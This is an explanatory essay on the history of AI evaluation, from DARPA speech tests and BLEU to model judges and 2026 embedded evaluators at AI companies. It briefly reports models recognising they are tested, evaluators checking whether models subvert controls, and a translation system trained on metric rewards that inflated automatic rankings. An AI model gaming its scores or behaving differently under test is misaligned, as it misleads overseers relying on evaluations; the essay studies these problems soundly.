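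Harpy, built by Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, performed best in 1976. It combined sounds, words and grammar in a single network, in which every permitted sentence was a path. To transcribe a recording, it followed many paths at once and kept dropping those that fitted the sound poorly. This technique, *beam search*, was the most widely used search method in speech recognition for decades. Reddy presented the results at a 1977 conference whose proceedings appeared as *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977). In a document-retrieval task, Harpy handled 1,011 words, spoken by men and women, with 5 per cent semantic errors, and responded about ten times faster than the target required. Reddy concluded that it had met the original goals and exceeded some.

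Pieraccini and Lubensky write that no system met the goals, while the National Research Council thought the best one might have. Reddy had a good case under the targets as worded, but they didn't specify how restrictive the grammar could be. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 words at each point in a sentence, so the recogniser seldom had to choose among anything close to its full vocabulary of 1,011 words. The contractors also worked on different tasks, so a lower error rate could have come from an easier task instead of a better recogniser. Harpy's five per cent error rate was impressive for its own task, but DARPA could not tell from it how close anyone was to a system for a different task.

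Reddy's paper also gives a good reason for repeated testing. The designer of such a system faced 10 to 15 decisions, with between three and ten reasonable options for each, and Reddy estimated that a million to a hundred million designs were possible. The choices affected one another, so nobody could judge one outside a complete system. His group therefore built a series of systems, learned what it could from each and threw most away. With a common test, other groups could have learned from the same series.

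### The common task method

DARPA paid for almost no speech recognition research for the next ten years. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the agency, revived it in 1986 by making evaluation the centre of the programme. This approach, which researchers came to call the *common task method*, has four parts: shared data, an agreed metric, unseen test material and a neutral scorer.

In a typical round of testing, the organisers collected recordings and had people transcribe them. They gave every team the same portion, with transcripts, for training and tuning, and kept the rest back for the test. The teams then received the remaining recordings without transcripts, ran their systems on them and returned the output. The US standards institute, now called NIST, scored all the output with the same program. The first tasks used speech read aloud on restricted subjects, with vocabularies of about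 1,000 words or more.

Most of these elements already existed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces many of the principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. Highleyman also sent his data to other researchers by post. Unlike Highleyman, DARPA could make the method a condition of funding.

Engineers who agreed with Pierce objected to the idea, saying that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Speech researchers felt they were back in first grade, being told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. The linguist Mark Liberman, who recounts these complaints, argues that no other kind of programme could have got American funding at the time. Officials who had paid for disappointing systems could now see scores that the builders had not produced themselves, and could chart them from year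 to year for the people who controlled the budget.

Liberman gives two further reasons for its success that have more to do with the researchers. The first is that the training data and the scoring rule were available between the official tests, so a team could hold back some of its own data, change one component, and see within an hour whether the error rate had fallen. According to Liberman, people who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. These hourly tests were a fair answer to Pierce, since each was a small experiment with nearly everything else held constant. Reddy's millions of possible designs also became less of an obstacle, because many teams could search them at once and compare results. The second reason is the community that formed around the tests. Taking part became so valuable that many groups joined without DARPA money.

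A team that tests hourly and keeps adjusting its system to the same examples will eventually overestimate how good the system is. The official test limited this error by using new recordings. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together let an evaluator treat a score as an estimate of performance on new material. The test examples must be independent of the system, they must be independent samples of the same kind of material, and there must be enough of them. Hidden recordings and a neutral scorer largely satisfy the first condition. The other two depend on how the organisers collect the recordings.

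Even when all three hold, the score applies only to the kind of material tested. A system that makes few errors on newspaper sentences read aloud will probably do about as well on other such sentences from similar speakers. Someone who wants to use it for telephone conversations needs separate evidence.

The method soon spread to written language. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987, programs extracted information from reports. One task was to fill in a form with the attackers, targets and weapons described in news stories about terrorist attacks. NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, TREC, in 1992 and gave every team the same documents and search requests. Assessors could not read the whole collection, so the organisers pooled the top results from all the systems, had people judge those, and treated everything else as irrelevant. This made large tests practical,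 but a later system would get no credit for finding relevant documents outside the pool.

Biologists adopted the approach too. Since 1994, the CASP contest has tested programs that predict protein structures. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that work judged in the contest led to a Nobel Prize in 2024.

### Did the contests narrow research?

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmark contests turned artificial intelligence into a "monoculture". On their account, researchers before the late 1980s explored many directions and judged progress by discussion and peer review. Benchmarks gave them a single standard, accuracy on a fixed set of examples, which let the field absorb newcomers quickly and show funders steady gains. But researchers also lost interest in work that didn't raise the scores, including explaining what systems do and making them cheaper to run,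 and they came to put most of their effort into larger and larger neural networks.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and found similar worries. They conclude that commercial and competitive pressures often put top scores ahead of wider social concerns, and that benchmarks influence how developers train models as well as how they measure them. They deliberately chose publications mainly about the faults of benchmarks, so the number of complaints can't show how often benchmarks go wrong. It does show that the concern is widespread, and more than half of the publications date from 2023 or later.

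The record in speech recognition is different. Huang and colleagues chart the word error rates from DARPA's annual evaluations between 1988 and 2006. The early tests used read speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, then 5,000 and 20,000. Later tests used broadcast speech, and then telephone conversations between people who were not adapting their speech for a machine. Each harder task began with a higher error rate, which the teams then brought down. A single average across all the years would hide most of this progress. The jumps in error rate also show that a good score on one kind of speech did not carry over to the next.

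The contests were only one cause of the progress. In the same account, Huang and colleagues call statistical learning, together with computing power and massive training data, the most significant driving force. The amount of speech and text data grew by several orders of magnitude over the period. No second speech community had the same computers and recordings but no shared tests, so nobody can say how much slower progress would have been without the tests. However, the evaluations were also one of the main reasons large shared collections of recordings existed.

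The history of particular methods gives some support to both sides. In the 1970s many linguists and artificial intelligence researchers doubted that a model as simple as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state, could represent language. Statistical systems won on neutral tests despite these doubts, whereas a panel of reviewers might well have rejected them. Nearly all the leading recognisers then used one statistical design until about 2010, although some researchers had tried neural networks much earlier. A new approach often performs worse than a mature one for its first few years, and a contest gives people little reason to stay with it. But once neural networks produced lower error rates, the common tests made the gain obvious and the field changed quickly.

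Koch and Peterson's argument about goals is therefore stronger than their argument about methods. In a contest, a new method can replace the prevailing one by scoring better, but the scores can't show that the metric has left something out. A team that worked on word error rate for twenty years had no reason to care whether its remaining errors fell on "me" or on "boston". To give teams a reason, the organisers had to change the test, as DARPA did with ATIS, an air-travel task that scored the answers callers received.

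### Outside evaluators at AI companies in 2026

NIST needed only a recogniser's output to score it. Output from a finished system is not enough to assess some of the risks that now worry AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

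Several companies have started to allow this. In February and March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares two of these arrangements with the DARPA tests.

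| | DARPA speech tests | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the test material | The organisers, who hide it from the teams until the test | Anthropic, which lets six METR staff use its internal tools | OpenAI, which gives six Apollo staff access to selected models and records for four months |
| Who scores, and how | NIST, by word error rate | METR, by weighing many kinds of evidence | Apollo, by assessing four claims about whether models try to subvert controls |
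| Who may publish | The organisers report scores on the same test for all teams | METR, though Anthropic may redact non-public information | Apollo, though OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

The biggest change is that the company being evaluated now holds the material. The speech organisers kept the test from the people whose systems they were scoring. In the new arrangements, the evidence consists of a company's own training records, unreleased models and monitoring logs, and the company decides what the evaluators see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz also thinks it falls short of the promise, though he praises the choice of assessors. The restrictions vary. For METR's first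 assessment, OpenAI chose the subject, its largest reinforcement learning run to date, but METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within the agreed access.

The assessors also do different jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI wrote the tests, and Transluce will judge how much they capture. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Work of this kind may well make models safer, but nobody can use the results to compare companies the way DARPA could compare its speech teams.

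Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but she notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Evaluators therefore have to use judgement where NIST used a scoring program, so readers have to trust them much more.

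Anthropic accepts that evaluators need to be independent and says they should not hold equity in the company they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR doesn't qualify as independent. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. He also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic had announced the arrangement, but the companies are still acting voluntarily. The social ties don't prove that METR's findings are biased, but they matter more here than they would have at NIST, where a friendly scorer could do little to alter a count of wrong words.

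The written rules are most detailed on publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Apollo has negotiated a similar right to publish, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

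The amount removed under these rules has varied. In the spring report on four companies, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader with the same material might have reached a different view.

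METR's main finding was that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. A House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information could help other AI developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

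The commercial reason is plausible, because evidence of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But that is a reason not to publish the evidence, and a second evaluator could still check METR's interpretation of it in private. The committee's chair made much the same point in a reply that day. Byrne (2026) asked Anthropic to supply the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December.

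## Automatic translation scores and language models as judges

Speech researchers could test a change to a system within an hour because a program did the scoring. Translation researchers had no such program. Carroll's 1966 experiment took 36 raters about five and a half hours each, and a team would have needed new ratings after each change to its system. Word error rate was little help because it aligns the output with one reference from left to right, and a good translation may put the same content in a different order. Developers wanted a score that a program could compute from references written once, and that allowed for some variety in wording.

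### BLEU, step by step

In 2002, Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". It measures how many of the short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a reference translation.

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and a program produces "the cat sat on mat". The scorer takes the output's sequences of one, two, three and four words, and finds the share of each length that also occurs in the reference. These shares are the *precisions*:

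- All five single words occur in the reference, so p₁ = 1.
- Three of the four pairs do ("on mat" does not), so p₂ = 3/4.
- Two of the three triples do, so p₃ = 2/3.
- One of the two four-word sequences does, so p₄ = 1/2.

If BLEU counted every match, the output "the the the the" would have a perfect p₁. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts, counting a sequence at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so this output's p₁ is 2/4.

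The scorer then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Here it is the fourth root of 1/4, or 0.707. But a program could get high precisions by leaving out everything difficult, so BLEU also has a *brevity penalty*. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty is 1 when *c* is at least *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when the output is shorter. Five words against six gives e^(−0.2), or 0.819. The whole formula is

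BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

which gives 0.819 × 0.707, or about 0.58. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) describes the penalty as a partial repair, and the same example shows why. "The cat sat on" has four perfect precisions and a penalty of e^(−0.5), so it scores 0.61, more than the nearly complete sentence.

"A cat was sitting on the rug" scores 0 because it shares three words and one pair with the reference but no triple, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Scorers can avoid this by *smoothing*, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. IBM designed BLEU for whole test sets, where the problem seldom arises because the scorer adds up the matches from all the sentences before dividing. The scorer can also use several references and give credit for a sequence that occurs in any of them.

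BLEU also fails on the invented maintenance instruction, because it scores the dangerous translation above the safe one. The reference was "Switch off the main switch before opening the flap", and counting shared words gave both translations 8/9. If the scorer ignores capitals and punctuation, BLEU gives 0.60 to the safe translation, "Before opening the flap, turn off the main switch", and 0.75 to the dangerous one, "Switch on the main switch before opening the flap". The dangerous translation has one wrong word near the beginning, so most of its longer word sequences still match the reference. Fewer match in the safe translation because it swaps the two halves of the sentence.

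### The evidence for BLEU and its critics

The IBM team checked BLEU against human ratings of five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. Some raters knew both languages and others knew only English. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), which reprints the results, reports that BLEU correlated well with the ratings. That correlation was enough to make BLEU useful to developers, who could now test a change whenever they liked. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), until recently virtually all papers on machine translation used BLEU as their main measure.

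However, this evidence came from only five translators and didn't cover every kind of system. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues compared two statistical translation systems with a rule-based one and found that BLEU underestimated the rule-based system. This was probably because statistical systems of the time built their output from phrases in existing human translations, so they tended to produce the same word sequences as the references. A rule-based system could choose different words that were just as correct. BLEU was therefore safer for comparing two versions of one system than systems of different designs, but people used it for both.

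They also criticised BLEU for depending so little on the order of the matching sequences. "Off the main switch turn before opening the flap" is barely English, but it contains the same matching sequences as the safe translation and gets the same score of 0.60.

In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Nitika Mathur and colleagues questioned the correlations between metric scores and human ratings, because one unusually bad system can dominate them. A correlation runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for perfect agreement. Suppose raters give four systems 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric gives the same systems 33, 32, 31 and 30. The metric ranks them in reverse, so the correlation is −1. If a fifth, much worse system gets 40 from the raters and 10 from the metric, the correlation over all five becomes 0.98. A developer who used the metric to compare any two of the four good systems would still choose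 the worse one.

Matt Post's *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) pointed out that BLEU scores from different papers were not always comparable either. The formula doesn't specify how to split a text into words. If a scorer leaves punctuation attached, "flap," and "flap." count as different words, so the safe maintenance instruction shares no four-word sequence with the reference and its score drops from 0.60 to 0. Post's program SacreBLEU standardized such choices and printed a line of settings that authors could publish with the score.

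The report on WMT's 2022 metrics contest included the words "Stop using BLEU" in its title. This is good advice for comparing strong systems, though BLEU can still identify poor translations and detect large improvements. It is least reliable for texts that give a good translator the most freedom. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared eight models' translations from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and found almost no correlation between BLEU's ranking of the models and the human ranking.

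### How to test a metric

WMT runs its contest for metrics on the translations from its main contest, which human raters already score. Teams submit programs that score the same translations, and the organisers measure how well each program agrees with the raters. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 of these programs in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

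They tested agreement at two levels. At the *system* level, they averaged each system's scores over the test set and checked whether the metric ranked the systems in the same order as the raters did. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares every pair of systems and accounts for how clear the difference is, so a metric is penalized little for reversing two systems that the raters could hardly separate. At the *segment* level, they checked whether the metric gave higher scores to the better translations of the same paragraph.

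The second task is much harder. A metric's random errors, like those of Carroll's raters, largely cancel out over a whole test set, but a user with one paragraph gets the full error. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three learned metrics on the human-scored translations from WMT25, which came from 37 systems. The metrics picked the better of two translations only 56 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Such a metric may be good enough for choosing which system to buy, but not for choosing which paragraphs a human translator needs to check.

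These figures are low partly because human raters disagree with one another. For WMT25, Kocmi had all the raters for a language pair score the same set of translations. Their scores correlated at 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English to Chinese. A metric cannot closely match individual ratings when the raters disagree this much.

### Learned metrics

The obvious remedy for BLEU's dependence on exact words was to use the vectors from neural language models. BERTScore, from 2020, gives each word in the output and the reference a vector that depends on its context, then pairs up the words by cosine similarity. "Turn off" can now get credit where the reference has "switch off". (So, to some extent, can "switch on", because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts.)

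COMET is a neural network trained to predict the scores that people gave to translations in past WMT contests. It converts the source text, the translation and the reference into vectors and calculates a score from them. The 2022 version, which Lavie and colleagues used as a baseline, was trained on scores from the 2017 to 2019 contests. CometKiwi works in a similar way but needs no reference, so it can score translations of texts that have no human translation.

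The accuracy of a metric of this kind is limited by its training data. For Fongbe, a language of Benin, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found that BERTScore gave three systems similar scores, from 0.832 to 0.884, although people scored the best one more than twice as high as the other two. In the challenge tests for WMT25, Lavie and colleagues found that metrics could overrate fluent text that was unrelated to the source. According to *In the Blind*, xCOMET, a learned metric that also marks errors, marked more than nine times as many errors per paragraph as one human annotator did. It often classed errors as major when people had classed them as minor.

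A simpler method, chrF, has also caught up with the learned metrics. Introduced in 2015, it works much like BLEU but compares sequences of characters, so "opened" gets partial credit for "opening". In the WMT25 tests on single segments, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, which is similar to BERTScore, all did better than the trained metrics that had led in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and don't fully explain it.

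### The WMT25 reversal

Developers can also use a learned metric as a training target. They can generate twenty translations of each sentence and keep the one with the highest score, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. If evaluators then use the same metric, the evaluation is circular, a problem Carroll had warned of. This happened in a large contest in 2025.

While the raters were still at work, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, which ranked the systems using only automatic scores. For most language pairs they combined five scores, three from the learned metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi and two from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which they had instructed to rate the translations. They put the scores on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the averages so that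 the best of N systems got 1 and the worst got N. They hoped the weaknesses of the different methods would balance out.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small system from Tencent, came first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. The human raters then scored the translations from 0 to 100. The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best with the raters overall.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, automatic rank score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic rank score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
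|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 94.9 |

The automatic scores had made Shy-hunyuan-MT look like the best translation system for almost every language, but human raters put Gemini in the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs they evaluated. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system for its size. It won ten language pairs among the small, openly available systems, and for Chinese the raters placed it well above Gemini.

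Kocmi thinks the system's training may be the cause. Its developers had used reinforcement learning with two rewards, a larger version of xCOMET and ratings from a language model, DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 rated translations by the same method that the organisers used with GPT-4.1 and Command A. One of the organisers' five scores was therefore closely related to the first reward, and two were closely related to the second. Averaging the scores couldn't remove an error that they shared. Several other systems whose developers had used metrics in training, or to choose among candidate translations, also dropped when people rated them, which supports this explanation. The organisers had warned of the problem when they published the automatic ranking.

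The result for Egyptian Arabic probably had a second cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety, and learned metrics typically have no information about which variety was requested. All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT better than Gemini. The two language models put Gemini ahead, but GPT-4.1, for example, gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, a gap of 9.5 points, compared with 57 points for the human raters.

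The organisers used the ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. For the rest, the automatic rank was the official result. For 2026, WMT instead planned to have people evaluate every submission that wasn't obviously broken, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. To keep the cost down, it would show raters the weaker systems less and less often as the results came in. The organisers presented the outcome in Budapest in November, and the conference programme, *WMT26*, lists their report as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

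### Language models as judges

A *model judge* is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. It needs no training for this task. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the source text, the translation, the criteria and sometimes a reference, and asks for a score or a list of errors. In pairwise comparisons, the prompt contains two translations and the judge picks one. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes a typical prompt, with instructions to compare the translations "strictly on quality" and ignore their order and length.

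Evaluators can change a judge's criteria by rewriting its prompt, which is a large advantage over BLEU and COMET. This matters now that users give instructions along with the text, for example to write informally or to leave the codes in a web page untouched. Judges can also evaluate tasks other than translation, such as answering open questions to a chatbot, for which no single reference makes sense.

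Judges now also agree with people better than the older metrics do. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces results from the WMT26 metrics contest. The segment column shows how well differences between an evaluator's scores match differences between human scores, and the system column shows soft pairwise accuracy. A perfect score in either column is 1.

| Evaluator | Type | Segments | Systems |
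|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | model judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | model judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | sequence overlap | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET XXL | learned metric | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | learned metric | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Both judges worked without a reference. The gap between them and the learned metrics is large, especially on single segments. Judges need not be large or expensive. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked systems better than traditional neural metrics did.

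The two overlap metrics rank systems better here than any of the learned ones, but the references may have helped them. WMT's references were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. *LocQE* (2026) found unusually high correlations for overlap metrics and attributed them to its use of corrected machine output as references. The references can't be the whole explanation, since chrF also did well on segments in 2025, when translators had written them from scratch. Another possible reason is that few developers train their systems to score well on chrF.

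Tencent's judge, TransRubric, tops the original table with 0.744 for segments. It ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the same model as the official entry in the first row, so its elaborate scoring instructions improved very little on the simpler entry. The team also ran TransRubric on two other models and compared it with ten human annotators who scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. TransRubric chose the better of two translations 59.9 per cent of the time, against an average of 54.7 per cent for the annotators, and only three annotators beat it. The correct answers came from experts who had revised the annotators' scores, which if anything favoured the annotators. This is good evidence that a judge can replace one hurried annotator, but even the best annotator reached only 61.3 per cent, so the comparison doesn't show that either can be trusted to score a single paragraph.

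The team also points out that TransRubric's scores varied much less over ten runs than the ten annotators' scores did. That comparison is less impressive, because the annotators were ten different people and a program that always gave a score of 50 would not vary at all.

### Order, length and familiar style

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described three biases in the 2023 study that made model judges popular. *Position bias* means the verdict depends on which answer comes first. *Length bias* is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher, and *self-preference* is its tendency to score its own output higher.

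Position bias is the easiest to detect. The evaluator shows the judge the same two translations twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the first one both times, the verdict reflects the order, and the evaluator can discard it or record a tie. Scoring each translation separately avoids the problem. To correct for length bias, evaluators can estimate statistically how much of a preference comes from length and subtract it. To reduce self-preference, they can use a judge from a different developer or a panel of judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did.

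Recent tests disagree about which of these biases remain. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language models from 2026 as judges and found length bias in all five but no position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that length made very little difference, but that two judges used in companies' products had severe position bias. Those two gave nearly identical verdicts when the test was repeated, so an evaluator who checked only for consistency would have passed them. The studies used different models and prompts, so their results may not apply to a new judge. Swapping the order of the answers takes only one extra run, so it is nearly always worth doing.

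Self-preference is harder to rule out. Tencent's report scores translation systems with two versions of its main method, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model as judges, and averages the results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself has the highest average, 94.1, two points ahead of the next system. When the report scores the same systems with a judge from OpenAI, DeepSeek comes fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Self-preference would produce this change in order, but the OpenAI judge's top four scores are so close that the change could have other causes.

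The preference may also be for a kind of text rather than a particular author. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions later work that linked the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. This could matter a great deal in translation, where machine output tends to follow the structure of the source and skilled human translators often depart from it.

One submission to the WMT26 contest, described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), may be an example. It had GPT-4.1 mini check each translation for fluency, accuracy and consistent use of names and terms, then scored the translation by the total severity of the errors the model listed. The roughly thirty entries it scored included two kinds of human translation. Machine translations that people had corrected got the best average rank, 1.3, while translations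 that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3, behind about ten machine systems.

Only two of the 21 language pairs had both a corrected and a fresh translation, so the averages could partly reflect differences between languages. But in both of those pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the corrected translation ranked first and the fresh one ranked fifteenth.

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The corrected translations may really have been better, because they were polished and the fresh ones were more like first drafts. Or the judge may have favored text that stays close to the source and marked a translator's freer choices as errors. They wrote before the human ratings were released and say they can't distinguish between these explanations without them. Running the judge again or using a second judge wouldn't settle the question, because another language model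 might favor the same kind of text.

### What agreement with people can establish

Ensembles and swapped orders deal with errors on which judges differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that they don't correct biases that all the judges share, so agreement among judges can be mistaken for confirmation. To find a shared bias, an evaluator has to compare the judges' ratings with human ratings.

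The usual figure for this comparison comes from Zheng and colleagues, whose strong judges agreed with human preferences on chat questions more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It needs a correction for luck. If a judge and a rater each choose between two answers and pick each one half the time, they will agree on 50 per cent of pairs by chance. *Cohen's kappa* removes this part:

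κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement of 80 per cent then becomes (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6. *Reliability without Validity* found that this correction lowered every judge's figure by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, the set of chat questions that Zheng's team used. It also found that a judge's rank could change by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. A model that judges chat answers well may therefore be mediocre at judging translations.

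Human ratings can also be unreliable. *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. If raters disagree widely, a judge can agree with them as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that if people had no real opinion on the items they rated, a judge's agreement with them is meaningless. This is a bigger concern for questions of taste than for translation, where "switch on" is wrong regardless of the raters' opinions.

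Automatic metrics and model judges that work well on ordinary text also may not work well on unusual text. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) studied English translations of Russian passages that contained internet memes. On average, three learned metrics and a model judge that read the whole text had near-zero or negative correlations with human evaluation. On the meme passages alone, the three metrics tended to rank translations made without any help among the best and those made with an analysis of the meme among the worst, while the human evaluation ranked them the other way round.

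Developers nevertheless train translation systems on judges' verdicts, as Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers did. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe a system that the company Cohere trained in five steps, one of which was reinforcement learning with a model judge's score as the reward. That step made translations more faithful to the source but worse in a few languages with little training data, which the developers blame on the judge's weakness in those languages. The average score barely changed, from 80.1 to 80.0, and a short further round of training raised it to 81.8. Those averages also come from a model judge, and Cohere had used the same scoring method to select its training examples, so the figures alone can't show how much of the improvement a human reader would notice.

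## Question-answering tests and the shortcuts systems found

Most factual questions have one right answer, so the answers are easier to score than translations, which can be worded well in several ways. Choosing the questions is harder, because a system that does well on one set may do badly on another that looks much the same.

### LUNAR and its 111 questions

William Woods and his colleagues at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote LUNAR so that geologists could search NASA's data on the Apollo 11 rocks without learning a programming language. LUNAR worked out the grammar of a question, turned it into a small search program, and ran that on a table of 13,000 entries from chemical analyses. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) gives the example "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" A geologist could ask this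 without knowing that the database listed such rocks under the code TYPEAS.

In January 1971 the team took LUNAR to a lunar science conference, where, as Woods recalled in *The Right Tools*, it took live questions from scientists. It answered 78 per cent of their 111 requests correctly. Another 12 per cent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and 10 per cent because the program could not work out the grammar or the meaning. People sometimes credit LUNAR with 90 per cent because the clerical errors were easy to correct during the demonstration or just after it. That figure is an estimate of how a repaired LUNAR would have done on the same questions, and new questions would probably have exposed new mistakes in the dictionary.

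The trial was also easier than it sounds. Harry Tennant points out in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* (Tennant, 1980), that someone first removed questions that went beyond the database and questions that made comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle. A typist entered the rest, so the program never had to deal with the geologists' own spelling and abbreviations. The trial therefore tested whether LUNAR could handle geologists' English, rather than whether it could tell them what they wanted to know. According to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, LUNAR had much more trouble with questions from people who were not geologists. Woods himself wrote that nobody had fully tested it in real operational use.

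Even so, this was much better evidence than anyone had for BASEBALL or SHRDLU, whose developers mainly published examples that worked. In the mid-1970s a researcher named Petrick recombined grammatical constructions from SHRDLU's published dialogue into new sentences, without adding words or concepts, and asked Winograd which of them the program could process. Winograd thought it could handle only a few, and Petrick called its coverage "spotty".

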